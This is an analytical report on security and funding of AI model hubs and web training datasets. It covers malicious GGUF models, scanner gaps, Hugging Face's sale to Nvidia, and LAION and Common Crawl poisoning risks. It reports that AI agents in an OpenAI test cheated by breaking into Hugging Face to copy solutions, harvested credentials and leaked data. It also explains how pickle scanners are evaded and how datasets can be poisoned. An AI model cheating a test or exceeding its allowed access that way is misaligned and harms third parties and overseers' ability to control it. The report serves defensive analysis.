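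The 31 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, and 28,412 of those were from one repository that contained no model. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download. This suggests that few downloads led to a machine that mined for long, although the attacker may have had other wallets. There were probably some real victims, since the researchers saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, begin mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

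On 24 November, two days before Düzgün's scan, the security firm JFrog found an account apparently run by an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the account published a fake version of a Llama model containing a program that stole passwords and keys and sent them to another repository on the Hub. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the program on its own machine and so published its own keys and task list. These showed that the agent was ARTEX, an attack tool, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

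About five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model. It had no weights, and the Hub showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. Only two posed as usable models, nine were malformed test repositories, and the other two appear from their names to have been for storing stolen data. JFrog found no data from anyone except the agent, so there is no known victim.

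Düzgün's five malicious models, the 31 fake Qwen2 repositories and JFrog's two models make a total of 38 in about three months, compared with the five in the one-day scan. That is still only about 12 per million models on the Hub. The true rate is certainly higher, because this count excludes malicious models that nobody has found or reported, and most of the 38 were found only because a researcher went looking.

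Counts of malicious models also leave out other misuses of the Hub. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, April 2026) describes an attacker who, without using a malicious model, spread malware through an npm package and kept the stolen data in private datasets on the Hub.

### How the Hub scans files

Hugging Face relies on several kinds of scanner. The first is ClamAV, a free antivirus program that compares files with descriptions of known malware. It runs each time somebody changes a repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. ClamAV belongs to the network equipment company Cisco, which announced that it would scan every public file on the Hub with an updated version. Programs like ClamAV are good at recognising catalogued malware but much worse at recognising new malware.

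Another tool, Picklescan, examines pickle files, which can run code when opened. It lists the functions a file would call, without running the file, and the Hub highlights any that look suspicious. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes a researcher who says Picklescan relies on a blacklist of dangerous functions. An attacker can get past it by finding one that isn't on the list. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* discusses the opposite approach, which is to list permitted functions and warn about all others. This would catch more attacks but raise false alarms about harmless models with unusual code. The same page warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that Hugging Face maintains its lists on a best-effort basis.

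Two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, also scan the Hub. Protect AI has done so since October 2024, according to its *4M Models Scanned*, and its scanner covers pickle, Keras and other formats. When JFrog's scanner finds code in a model file, it goes beyond listing functions and analyses what the code does, to reduce false alarms.

All these scanners can miss malicious models. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a test in which the firm uploaded a malicious pickle file and the Hub did not detect it. In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reported another fake Qwen2 model, which had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. Every scanner had either found no issue or still had the file in its queue. Antipov reports that Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners checked the autumn's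 fake Qwen2 models for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not recognise what the ordinary Python code was doing.

Hugging Face's malware scanner may also miss large files. In July 2026 the company's documentation described the scanner as covering every file, but by late November, according to KIberblick, it mentioned a limit of 2 gigabytes. GGUF files are often larger. The 226,310 GGUF repositories in Düzgün's scan held 2.56 petabytes, an average of about 11 gigabytes each, though one repository can contain several files. One of Mir2k's models had 9 billion weights and would take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, so if the limit applies, the scanner never examined that file. Scanning it might not have helped, since antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert when Düzgün ran them on the Mir2k files.

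The hidden program would have been fairly easy to find with a check designed for it. A scanner can read a GGUF file's header, work out where the weights should end and compare that with the file's size. It doesn't need to recognise the program or even read the weights. Chat templates are harder to check because they legitimately add instructions, and a scanner has to decide which ones are malicious.

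Code scanners can't detect a backdoor in a model's weights, because the backdoor contains no code. The file can also have the same format and size as a clean one. A favourable scan result means that the file is probably safe to open, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers are safe to rely on. Testing the original model isn't enough for GGUF users either, because a model can behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after somebody converts it to a smaller format.

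### Flagged models in other people's software

A malicious model matters more if other developers build on it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied how widely this happens, using 16,977 models on the Hub that Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They searched GitHub for the models' exact names and used the Hub's records to find models derived from them and applications that mentioned them.

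Of the flagged models, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in at least one public project. Their names appeared in more than 21,000 places in the code of over 5,000 repositories. There were also 419 derived models, 185 software packages and more than 1,200 applications on the Hub. One popular model, which classifies text by sentiment, had about 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories, five of which also distributed container images that included it.

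By April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million repositories, so as many as 1.2% of models may carry a flag, thousands of times the share that Düzgün found to be malicious. But a flag can mean that a file contains code that might run when someone loads it, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code in model files is not always malicious. Some dangerous files are experiments. DeepLearning.AI's *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes earlier flagged models that came from a South Korean research network and may have been made by security researchers.

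A project can name a model without loading it, for example in a list or a comparison of models. Nguyen and colleagues therefore examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories more closely, leaving out test files. They converted the code into graphs that show where the model's name goes after it first appears, and searched these for recurring patterns. Some projects loaded the model directly, while others first passed its name through several functions. None of the patterns included a check of the model's origin or safety, and developers often switched off protections or relied on permissive default settings.

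The search picked out frequent patterns, so it could have missed a few careful projects that did check. Still, it suggests that a warning on the Hub's website often has little effect on software that downloads the model automatically. Perhaps nobody looks at the model's page again after a developer writes its name into a program. A warning would probably work better if the library refused to load a flagged model unless the developer explicitly overrode it.

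### Applications hosted on model hubs

Many people use models without downloading them, through applications that run on a hub's servers. Hugging Face calls these applications Spaces. They pose a somewhat different risk, because users may type private information into them and developers may store keys for other services there.

In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) analysed 972,546 public applications from Hugging Face, ModelScope and Replicate, mostly from Hugging Face, collected between September 2024 and December 2025. They built a tool that applies fixed rules to each application's code and settings, and traces data through the program to see whether a user's input could reach a dangerous operation. They checked samples of the results by hand.

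Researchers found 27 applications with a backdoor in their code, about 28 per million. This is close to the rate for malicious GGUF models, but the two studies looked for such different things that the similarity may be a coincidence. Some of the backdoors had lasted more than a year, and some had spread because the hubs let developers copy an application along with its code.

Ordinary weaknesses were far more common than backdoors. The tool flagged 1,442 applications in which a user might be able to run commands on the server, and 139,475 that used outdated components with known flaws. The second group makes up 14% of all the applications and is more than 5,000 times as large as the group with backdoors. Many of these applications are probably demonstrations that their developers published once and forgot. Ordinary open source software has a similar maintenance problem, but here even the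 developer may have stopped caring about the application, so a grant for its upkeep would make little sense. The hub could instead update the components automatically or switch off unmaintained applications.

The hubs' own design caused some of the problems. Another 936 applications may have leaked passwords or keys through their public logs, even though the developers had followed the official instructions for storing these secrets. On Hugging Face, access credentials still worked after an application changed owners, and two applications with different names could end up with the same web address. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the hubs and received $2,369 in rewards from Hugging Face, less than half of what the person behind the fake Qwen2 models is thought to have earned.

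### How many people were harmed

Download counts are a poor guide to harm, partly because attackers can inflate them. In May 2026 a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, with an almost identical description, became the top trending repository on the Hub. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) reports that it showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, and that the attacker was suspected of inflating both numbers to make the model look trustworthy. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the malware worked only on Windows and only if the user ran one of the supplied files. The repository's recorded downloads, a hundred times those of Düzgün's five models combined, may therefore overstate how many more people it harmed.

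A low rate of malicious models can also be misleading if people don't choose models at random. All five malicious models in Düzgün's scan were labeled uncensored. Someone who only downloads models from their original developers would probably never encounter one, while someone who often tries modified versions from unknown accounts faces a risk greater than one in 45,000. Attackers can also attract more users by imitating a well-known model or getting their own onto the trending list.

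It is hard to say whether the problem is growing. Reports of malicious models became more frequent during 2026, but more researchers were looking for them, and nobody has yet repeated Düzgün's scan to see how the rate has changed. The ARTEX case shows that an agent can build a malicious model, test it and try again with a different design within a day. If this becomes routine, the number of malicious uploads could rise quickly, even if each one reaches few people. But automation also helps defenders, as Düzgün was able to scan more than 3 million repositories in a day.

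Much of this evidence comes from people with something to sell or promote. JFrog, Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Pluto Security and Cisco sell security products, and several of the researchers working with Gu are from the Chinese security company QI-ANXIN. Trail of Bits described its successful test file while introducing its own scanner. Düzgün gives a scanner away but benefits if people think they need it. These sources have reason to emphasise large download counts, although they also report some inconvenient facts. JFrog, for example, found a malicious model that drew no warning on a hub that uses JFrog's scanner.

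### Whether more money would improve the scanning

The Next Web (2026) argues that the AI industry has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on models and infrastructure but only a fraction of that on securing the repositories that distribute them. This is surely true, but it doesn't show that the Hub's scanners miss malicious models for lack of money. Hugging Face has a sizeable income, and large companies supply most of the scanning.

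Picklescan comes closest to the familiar pattern of a critical tool with very few maintainers. Hugging Face's documentation lists it among the tools the company has developed, but the link leads to an individual's GitHub account. This doesn't show how many people maintain it or who pays them. Its main weakness is its reliance on a blacklist of dangerous functions. More staff could expand the list faster, but attackers could keep looking for functions it misses.

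The failure to check chat templates is more revealing because people knew about the danger in advance. Pillar Security publicly demonstrated the attack sixteen months before Düzgün found hidden instructions in real attacks. Hugging Face or one of its partners could have begun searching for suspicious templates in that time. A single researcher later searched the whole Hub, so a company of Hugging Face's size could almost certainly have afforded to do the same. No public record shows that anyone at Hugging Face wanted to add such a check but lacked the money or staff. It seems more likely that the check was not a priority while the attack existed only in demonstrations.

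## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and its sale to Nvidia

Files on the Hugging Face Hub mostly endanger the people who download them. In July 2026, however, AI agents running on two OpenAI models used an uploaded dataset to break into the company's own internal systems, where they stayed for a weekend. Seven weeks later the company agreed to sell itself to Nvidia. Hugging Face had far more money than the Python Software Foundation, so the break-in is a useful test of whether money makes a hub secure.

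### What the agents reached

OpenAI was measuring how well the models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to do so. It had meant to isolate the test from the internet. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs what followed. In its summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company concludes that the agents were trying to cheat. They had inferred that the Hub might hold the test's solutions and broke in to copy them.

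The intruders entered through the pipeline that processes uploaded datasets. When somebody publishes a dataset, the Hub opens it automatically, for instance to show visitors the first few rows, so the company's own computers have to read files from strangers.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and took full control of at least one server. They also gained administrator access to an internal cluster, a group of computers managed together. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first worker to controlling parts of several clusters in less than 13 hours.

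Customers lost much less. According to the summary Schneier quotes, the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and some technical records of searches. OpenAI adds that the agents copied some of the private data into public repositories on the Hub, and in at least one case encrypted it first.

Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. The company's first repairs, listed in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), were to close the flaws in the pipeline, rebuild the affected servers, replace the stolen credentials and begin replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. It advised users to replace their access tokens, although it had no evidence that anyone had altered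 their public models or datasets.

### How sure the company can be that nobody altered a model

In its July disclosure, Hugging Face said its published packages and container images were "verified clean", which implies that somebody checked them. It made a weaker claim about public models, datasets and applications, saying only that it had "found no evidence of tampering". The strength of that claim depends on what the company's logs record and how thoroughly its staff had searched them. By 27 July the company was more confident and said the break-in had affected no customer-facing content beyond the five datasets.

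Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "no unauthorized package shipped" does not mean the agents lacked the access to change one. They could write to some of the company's code. According to OpenAI, on 13 July they changed a private code repository, proposed merging the change and triggered automated checks. Nobody merged or released the change.

The evidence also comes mostly from the two companies involved. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, but there may be others it couldn't recover. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account, so the companies' agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had worked separately. OpenAI also had two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, review the models' behaviour. Their review may explain why the agents attacked, but it can't show whether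 every file on the Hub is intact.

Tampering still seems unlikely, mainly because it would not have helped the agents find the solutions. For the same reason, the apparent lack of tampering is weak evidence that Hugging Face could have stopped an attacker who wanted to alter something.

Such an attacker might have targeted the Transformers library, which gets about 125,000 installs an hour. If 40 to 50% of those installs fetched the newest version, as PyPI estimated for LiteLLM, a malicious release would reach roughly 50,000 to 60,000 installs an hour until someone stopped it. Neither company's account shows that the agents could have published a malicious release, but the second LiteLLM compromise showed that an attacker who controls a project's build system can use it to publish malicious code.

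An altered model would spread more slowly, though a backdoor in its weights would be much harder to notice. The file's hash would change, but most users who check a hash get it from the Hub, where an intruder with enough access might be able to change the listed hash too.

An independent record of the hashes would help with this. A 32-byte hash for each of ten files in 3 million models would fill slightly less than one gigabyte, so a university library could keep the whole list and update it daily. The list would let someone outside Hugging Face confirm that a file had not changed since its developer uploaded it, which the public now mostly has to take on trust. It could not show that a model was safe when it was uploaded.

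### Was Hugging Face badly prepared?

Critics can point to Hugging Face's own description of the failure, which Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* recounts: the company's detection system connected the warning signs but failed to alert the staff on call. The company changed its alerts afterwards, which suggests that it had no reliable weekend cover. SC Media argues that the important flaws were in ordinary code for processing data and isolating programs, where anyone willing to look could have found them.

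The agents' later moves were not very original either. Secure Blink, a security company, notes that human attackers also commonly harvest cloud credentials and use them to move between clusters. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the agents relied mostly on exposed service credentials once they were inside. It recommends narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, which would also have limited the damage at LiteLLM. Hugging Face had already had a warning in 2024, when it disclosed that an intruder might have obtained passwords and keys that developers had stored with their applications on the Hub.

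Very few companies had faced an attacker like the one that broke into Hugging Face. Axios described the break-in as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The recovered actions alone averaged about 160 an hour over four and a half days. Each early probe looked too minor to justify an alarm, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Willison (2026) calls the attack very sophisticated and thinks the best models, without their safeguards, will find a way in wherever one exists.

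Hugging Face's investigators also lost some time, though only after the agents had got in, because safeguards on the commercial AI models they first tried blocked requests containing real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that they could run on their own computers. Hugging Face now advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack.

Hugging Face accepts that a capable person could have found the same flaws, but argues that an attacker working at machine speed makes ordinary weaknesses more damaging. Its critics accept that the speed was new. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a company in Hugging Face's position should have expected it by July 2026.

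Hugging Face was slow to react to its own alerts, but OpenAI was slower, even though it had far more money and knew these models better than anyone. OpenAI's agents also broke into its own research systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert about the test on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had told the public. It acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

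A shortage of money is therefore an unconvincing explanation for the break-in. Hugging Face could probably have afforded reliable weekend cover too. If that took six more engineers at $300,000 a year each, it would cost $1.8 million a year, a little over 1% of the company's revenue. The company changed its alerts within days of the attack, which suggests nobody had considered this urgent before. Changing them earlier might have helped a good deal, because the agents did most of their damage on a Saturday and Sunday.

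Blaming Hugging Face for its defences can also distract from who caused the harm. Schneier asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the main US law against computer break-ins. A commenter on his post replied that the law may not apply, because OpenAI seems to have been reckless but not to have intended an attack. Either way, Hugging Face's staff had to work around the clock to clean up after another company's experiment. If developers had to pay for such damage, they would have more reason to contain their tests, and shared services would bear less of the cost.

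### Who pays for the Hub

Most people use the Hub for free. Hugging Face has covered the cost with about $395 million from investors and revenue from selling private features and computing power to businesses. The sale to Nvidia values the company at about 86 times its revenue, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*. That implies revenue of about $150 million a year, which is about 35 times what the Python Software Foundation took in during 2024 and about $8 for each of the 18 million users Huang mentions.

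These figures don't show how much Hugging Face spends on security, and as a private company it doesn't have to publish that. But it doesn't seem to have been desperate for funds. In 2025 it refused an investment from Nvidia, which already owned a small share of it. That would have been hard to do if it couldn't pay for its servers. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached Nvidia in 2026, and on 3 September Nvidia announced that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion.

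EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that about $11.9 billion of the purchase price will go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to an employee retention programme. Keeping experienced staff may well help security, because the people who built the Hub know best how to repair it. But none of the purchase price is for running the Hub, so any spending on servers or reviewers would have to be additional.

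Nvidia could easily afford Hugging Face. NVIDIA (2026) reports revenue of $96.2 billion for a single quarter. At that rate, Nvidia takes in the price of Hugging Face in about 12 days and Hugging Face's annual revenue in less than four hours. The Hub would become a very small part of Nvidia. That could protect it from a bad year, but the Hub's own sales would no longer have much influence on how Nvidia treated it.

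### The regulators and the deal

When the companies announced the deal, they expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Delangue said in early December that this was still the plan. The deal depends on regulators' approval.

The US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the Hub to hurt its rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The Reuters story relied on two unnamed people, but EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) notes that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry. The department had already spent years examining Nvidia's deals and the way it sells chips, and France has its own investigation.

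An inquiry like this is a much smaller step than a lawsuit to block the deal. The department declined to comment but said it would keep giving priority to the advancement of AI, which doesn't sound like opposition to the purchase. If it has concerns, it could ask for binding conditions and let the purchase go ahead.

### What Nvidia has promised

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that the Hub will stay open to models from every developer and will continue to support other companies' chips and cloud services. He says nobody will need Nvidia's hardware to build on the Hub or deploy models through it. He also writes that Nvidia's infrastructure and engineers can help improve the Hub's reliability and safety.

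Nvidia has a good commercial reason to keep most of these promises. It sells the chips on which many people run open models, so it profits when more people use those models. If it shut out models made for AMD's or Intel's chips, developers might move elsewhere and their users might follow, and Nvidia would gain little from a hub that few people used. It is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the Hub, and has published more than 500 models there.

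But those 500 models compete with everyone else's, and Nvidia would own the site where people choose between them. It could gain an advantage without banning a rival. The Hub could support a new Nvidia chip on the day of its release and take three months to support a competitor's. It could also show Nvidia's models first in search results, or choose default settings that run best on Nvidia's hardware. None of this would clearly break a promise to remain open. Nvidia has already added code to llama.cpp that runs only on its own chips.

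Huang's post does not mention search rankings, default settings, how quickly the Hub will support rival hardware, or what Nvidia may do with the Hub's records. Those records could show which models are becoming popular and which companies are trying them, often before anyone has announced a product. Such information would be valuable to a chip maker, and Nvidia's competitors might hesitate to use a hub that collected it for a rival.

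Huang offers to invest but gives no amount or timetable, and he does not say whether the money would go into security or into the features that businesses pay for. He also does not promise to keep the Hub free to use. Nvidia could keep it open to everyone and still tightly limit free downloads, which would most affect the students and volunteers who now use it at no cost.

It is also unclear how firmly the promises bind Nvidia. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) counts four promises and traces three of them to a document that Nvidia filed with the US financial regulator. The fourth, that nobody will need Nvidia's hardware, comes only from Huang. A statement in a filing carries some weight because shareholders can sue a company that misleads them. However, shareholders would not be the ones to suffer if the Hub became less neutral, and some might profit.

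Huang, who had made the promises, left his post as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) reported uncertainty about Nvidia's strategy, since he had actively defended open models. Delangue responded by restating his own commitment to open source AI. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November and he resumed the job on 1 December. His return was good for Hugging Face, but for 11 days it was unclear whether the next chief executive would share his view of the Hub.

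Inside the Suits proposes checking, a year after the purchase, whether someone can still upload a model built for AMD's or Intel's chips, and whether others can download and run it through the Hub on equal terms. This is a sensible test that should reveal open discrimination, though it could miss small delays or a change in the search results. Regulators could cover more of these cases by requiring Nvidia to publish how the Hub ranks models and how long it takes to support each new chip.

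### A hub that is hard to replace

The Hub is as critical to open AI as PyPI is, but it isn't short of money. Its weakness has more to do with how much one company controls. Hugging Face runs the Hub, maintains Transformers and the main tokenizer library, and employs the core developers of llama.cpp and safetensors. In July, intruders who entered through a single service obtained credentials for many of the company's other systems within a weekend. After the sale, a change of policy at Nvidia could affect the Hub and all of these software projects at once.

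Alternatives such as ModelScope and Ollama exist, and the licences of most open models allow other sites to host copies. Moving would still take a lot of work, because thousands of public programs download models from the Hub by name. Somebody would have to change each program or persuade the maintainers of the download libraries to make them download from another site.

Copying the files in advance would be expensive but feasible. The GGUF repositories held about 2.56 petabytes in November. At a typical cloud storage price of $20 per terabyte a month, a second copy would cost about $600,000 a year, not counting the cost of sending files to users. The whole Hub is much larger, but a copy of the few thousand most popular models would protect most people against a long outage or a sudden change in the rules.

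A grant to Hugging Face would therefore be a poor use of public money, since the company can already pay for its own security and will soon have a far richer owner. The money would do more good at an outside organisation that kept copies of the most popular models and a list of their hashes. Regulators could reduce the cost of this work by requiring Nvidia to let such an organisation copy public files in bulk, and the best time to seek that requirement is before they approve the sale.

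## LAION and Common Crawl: web datasets from small nonprofits

Hugging Face can pay for its own security, but many of the models on its Hub were trained on data collected by much poorer organisations. Common Crawl is the main source of text for open language models, and LAION supplied images and captions for several of the first popular image generators. Neither has had enough staff to look at more than a tiny part of its data.

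### What the two organisations provide

Common Crawl runs a crawler, a program that visits websites and saves their pages. It publishes a new crawl about once a month. The latest contains 2.2 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*. The whole archive goes back to 2008 and takes up more than 10 petabytes.

Because many of these pages are spam or duplicates, developers usually train on filtered versions, such as Google's C4 or Hugging Face's FineWeb. Common Crawl's *About* traces more than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens to the archive and lists BLOOM, Falcon and Meta's first LLaMA among the other models that used it. It also cites a Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered Common Crawl data.

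LAION's members built its datasets by searching Common Crawl's saved web pages for images with descriptive text, then using an AI model to keep the pairs in which the text seemed to fit the image. Nobody checked the pairs by hand, according to Gulf News. LAION-400M, released in 2021, has about 400 million pairs, and LAION-5B, released the next year, has more than 5 billion. LAION publishes only the captions and the images' web addresses, so developers must download the images from the original sites. LAION's *Democratizing AI through community organizing* lists Google's Imagen and Meta's Make-A-Video as users of LAION-400M, and Stable Diffusion as a user of a selection called LAION-Aesthetics.

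### Who pays for them

In 2020, the year OpenAI published GPT-3, Common Crawl took in $75,014 and spent $128,538, according to Siviq, a website that reproduces US tax filings. Until then, nearly all its money had come from the family foundation of its founder, the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz. Common Crawl Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for 2023 shows contributions of $1.3 million but no employee earning more than $50,000. The only contractor paid more than that was a software developer, who received $130,517. Common Crawl then grew quickly. In 2024 it spent $1.33 million and had a full-time executive director and chief technology officer, and in 2026 it has about 18 staff.

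AI companies paid for much of this growth. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000 in 2023 and again in 2024. Together they matched the Elbaz foundation's $500,000 each year and provided 39% of all contributions in 2023 and 34% in 2024. Hugging Face gave $25,000 and Microsoft gave $20,000 in 2024, according to Siviq. Neither Google nor Meta is named as a donor for either year, although both have trained models on the data.

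These figures are hard to reconcile with *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Common Crawl's reply to an article in The Atlantic about its ties to the AI industry. The reply described donations from AI companies and other recent supporters as "a small fraction" of its operating needs. The explanation may be that those needs include storage, which Amazon donates. At a typical price of $20 per terabyte a month, 10 petabytes would cost roughly $2.4 million a year. Adding that to Common Crawl's 2024 spending lowers the share from OpenAI and Anthropic to about 13%. But the organisation would then depend on Amazon more than on any other donor, much as PyPI depends on Fastly and Amazon.

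LAION has had even less money. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Christoph Schuhmann, who teaches physics and computer science at a German high school, ran it with a small team of volunteers. They assembled the big dataset for roughly $10,000, according to the newsletter article *LAION Roars*. Hugging Face made a one-off donation in 2021. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, then offered to pay for computing power, and his company later released Stable Diffusion. LAION has also asked the public for money in an online appeal, *Democratize Artificial Intelligence*. As a German registered association, it does not have to publish its accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much money it has now.

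### How a link can lead to a different picture

A LAION list stays the same after publication, but the pictures it links to may change. People rent domain names and sometimes stop paying for them. Anyone can then rent the name and put a different picture at the old address. A developer who downloads the dataset later receives the new picture with the old caption.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads the images see different things. They examined ten datasets in 2022 and found expired domains in every one. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. Expired domains generally held a larger share of the images in older datasets, with 6.48% in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity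 photographs, compared with 0.29% in the English part of LAION-5B. But even COYO-700M had expired domains on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers rented six expired domains from each one and recorded the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Rather than poison them, they returned an error message for every image request and put a page on each domain that explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner. They tested the effect of poisoning only on a private copy of LAION-400M, where changing 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

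Text from Wikipedia has a related weakness. Developers normally download the complete copies that Wikipedia publishes twice a month instead of crawling the site. If somebody makes a false edit just before an article is copied, the edit stays in that copy even if a volunteer removes it from the website minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

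### Which defences dataset makers adopted

Dataset maintainers can guard against changed images by publishing a hash of each image along with its address. The developer's software then hashes each image it downloads and discards any that don't match. At 32 bytes each, hashes for 5.5 billion images would fill about 177 gigabytes, which costs less than $4 a month to store. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and all three parts of LAION-5B, added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also wrote a hash-checking option for img2dataset, the free tool used for about three-quarters of the downloads they saw, and Google stored backup copies of the hashes.

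DataComp, a collection of 12.8 billion image links released in 2023, came with hashes, but three other collections released that year did not. One came from Hugging Face and another from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, so lack of money can't explain the omission. The reason may be that strict checking discards a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the rest had probably changed because websites resized or recompressed them. A developer who checked hashes would lose more than 60% of the available images to prevent an attack that nobody had seen.

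The researchers proposed copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day to include volunteers' corrections. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report any change to the copies.

Common Crawl is harder to protect because nobody has a trustworthy earlier version of each page to compare it with, and no volunteers correct the whole web. Expired links matter less, since Common Crawl stores the pages themselves and everybody who downloads a crawl gets the same text. But Common Crawl cannot edit an archive file after publication. If someone found a poisoned page in an old crawl, the staff could hide it from the search index and skip it in future, and the makers of filtered datasets could leave it out, but the page would remain in the archive.

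Daniel Alber and colleagues (2025) examined the Pile, a large text dataset that includes part of Common Crawl, in *Nature Medicine*. They found that just over a quarter of its mentions of medical concepts were in the parts without expert or community moderation. Somebody could insert false medical advice there, but the study's count doesn't show that anybody has.

### Suspected abuse images in LAION-5B

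The most serious known problem with these datasets, which no attacker caused, was that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, reported this on 20 December 2023. Its researcher David Thiel had found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations, chiefly the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, had confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M that week. This stopped new downloads from LAION, but did not remove the copies developers already had or change the models they had trained.

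LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, after more than eight months. It had removed 2,236 links from a list of about 5.5 billion, or about one in every 2.5 million. The Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had supplied lists of addresses and hashes of known abuse images, so LAION could find matches without anyone looking at the pictures. Such lists cannot identify an image that no one has reported before, so it was reasonable for TechCrunch's headline to say that LAION "claims" to have removed the material.

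Checking the images by eye would have been impractical. At one second per image, reviewing the dataset would take about 1.5 million hours, or some 770 years of full-time work. At $20 an hour, that would cost about $31 million, roughly 3,000 times what the dataset cost to assemble. In many countries, ordinary reviewers also cannot legally search for this material, and the work can harm the people who do it. Matching hashes is far cheaper, but only a few organisations may hold the hash lists, so LAION needed those organisations' cooperation more than money.

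LAION knew of the risk before the scandal. Researchers led by Abeba Birhane reported in 2021 that LAION-400M contained explicit images, including depictions of rape. The news site 404 Media found that a LAION engineer had written in an online chat that year that the team had tried to remove child abuse images but could not guarantee they were all gone. This evidence does not show that LAION had a better method ready and lacked the money to use it.

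The dataset's richest users also knew what it contained. Google's researchers wrote in their 2022 description of Imagen that LAION-400M was known to contain pornography and racist slurs, and they cited the risk of harmful output as a reason not to release the model. Google could easily have afforded to clean the dataset for everybody, but it protected itself by keeping the model private. Stability AI released its own model a few months later. This is a fairly pure case of the free-rider problem, because most of the benefits of a clean public dataset would have gone to Google's competitors.

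A university and several charities did much of the checking, and they had funding problems too. In June 2024, two months before the cleaned version appeared, the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding down the Observatory. The university denied it was dismantling the group but acknowledged that the group's founding grants would soon run out.

### Whether anyone has poisoned these datasets

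There is no documented case of an attacker poisoning LAION's datasets or Common Crawl to corrupt a model. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of poisoning by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one suspicious domain in the dataset of 3.3 million images, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M.

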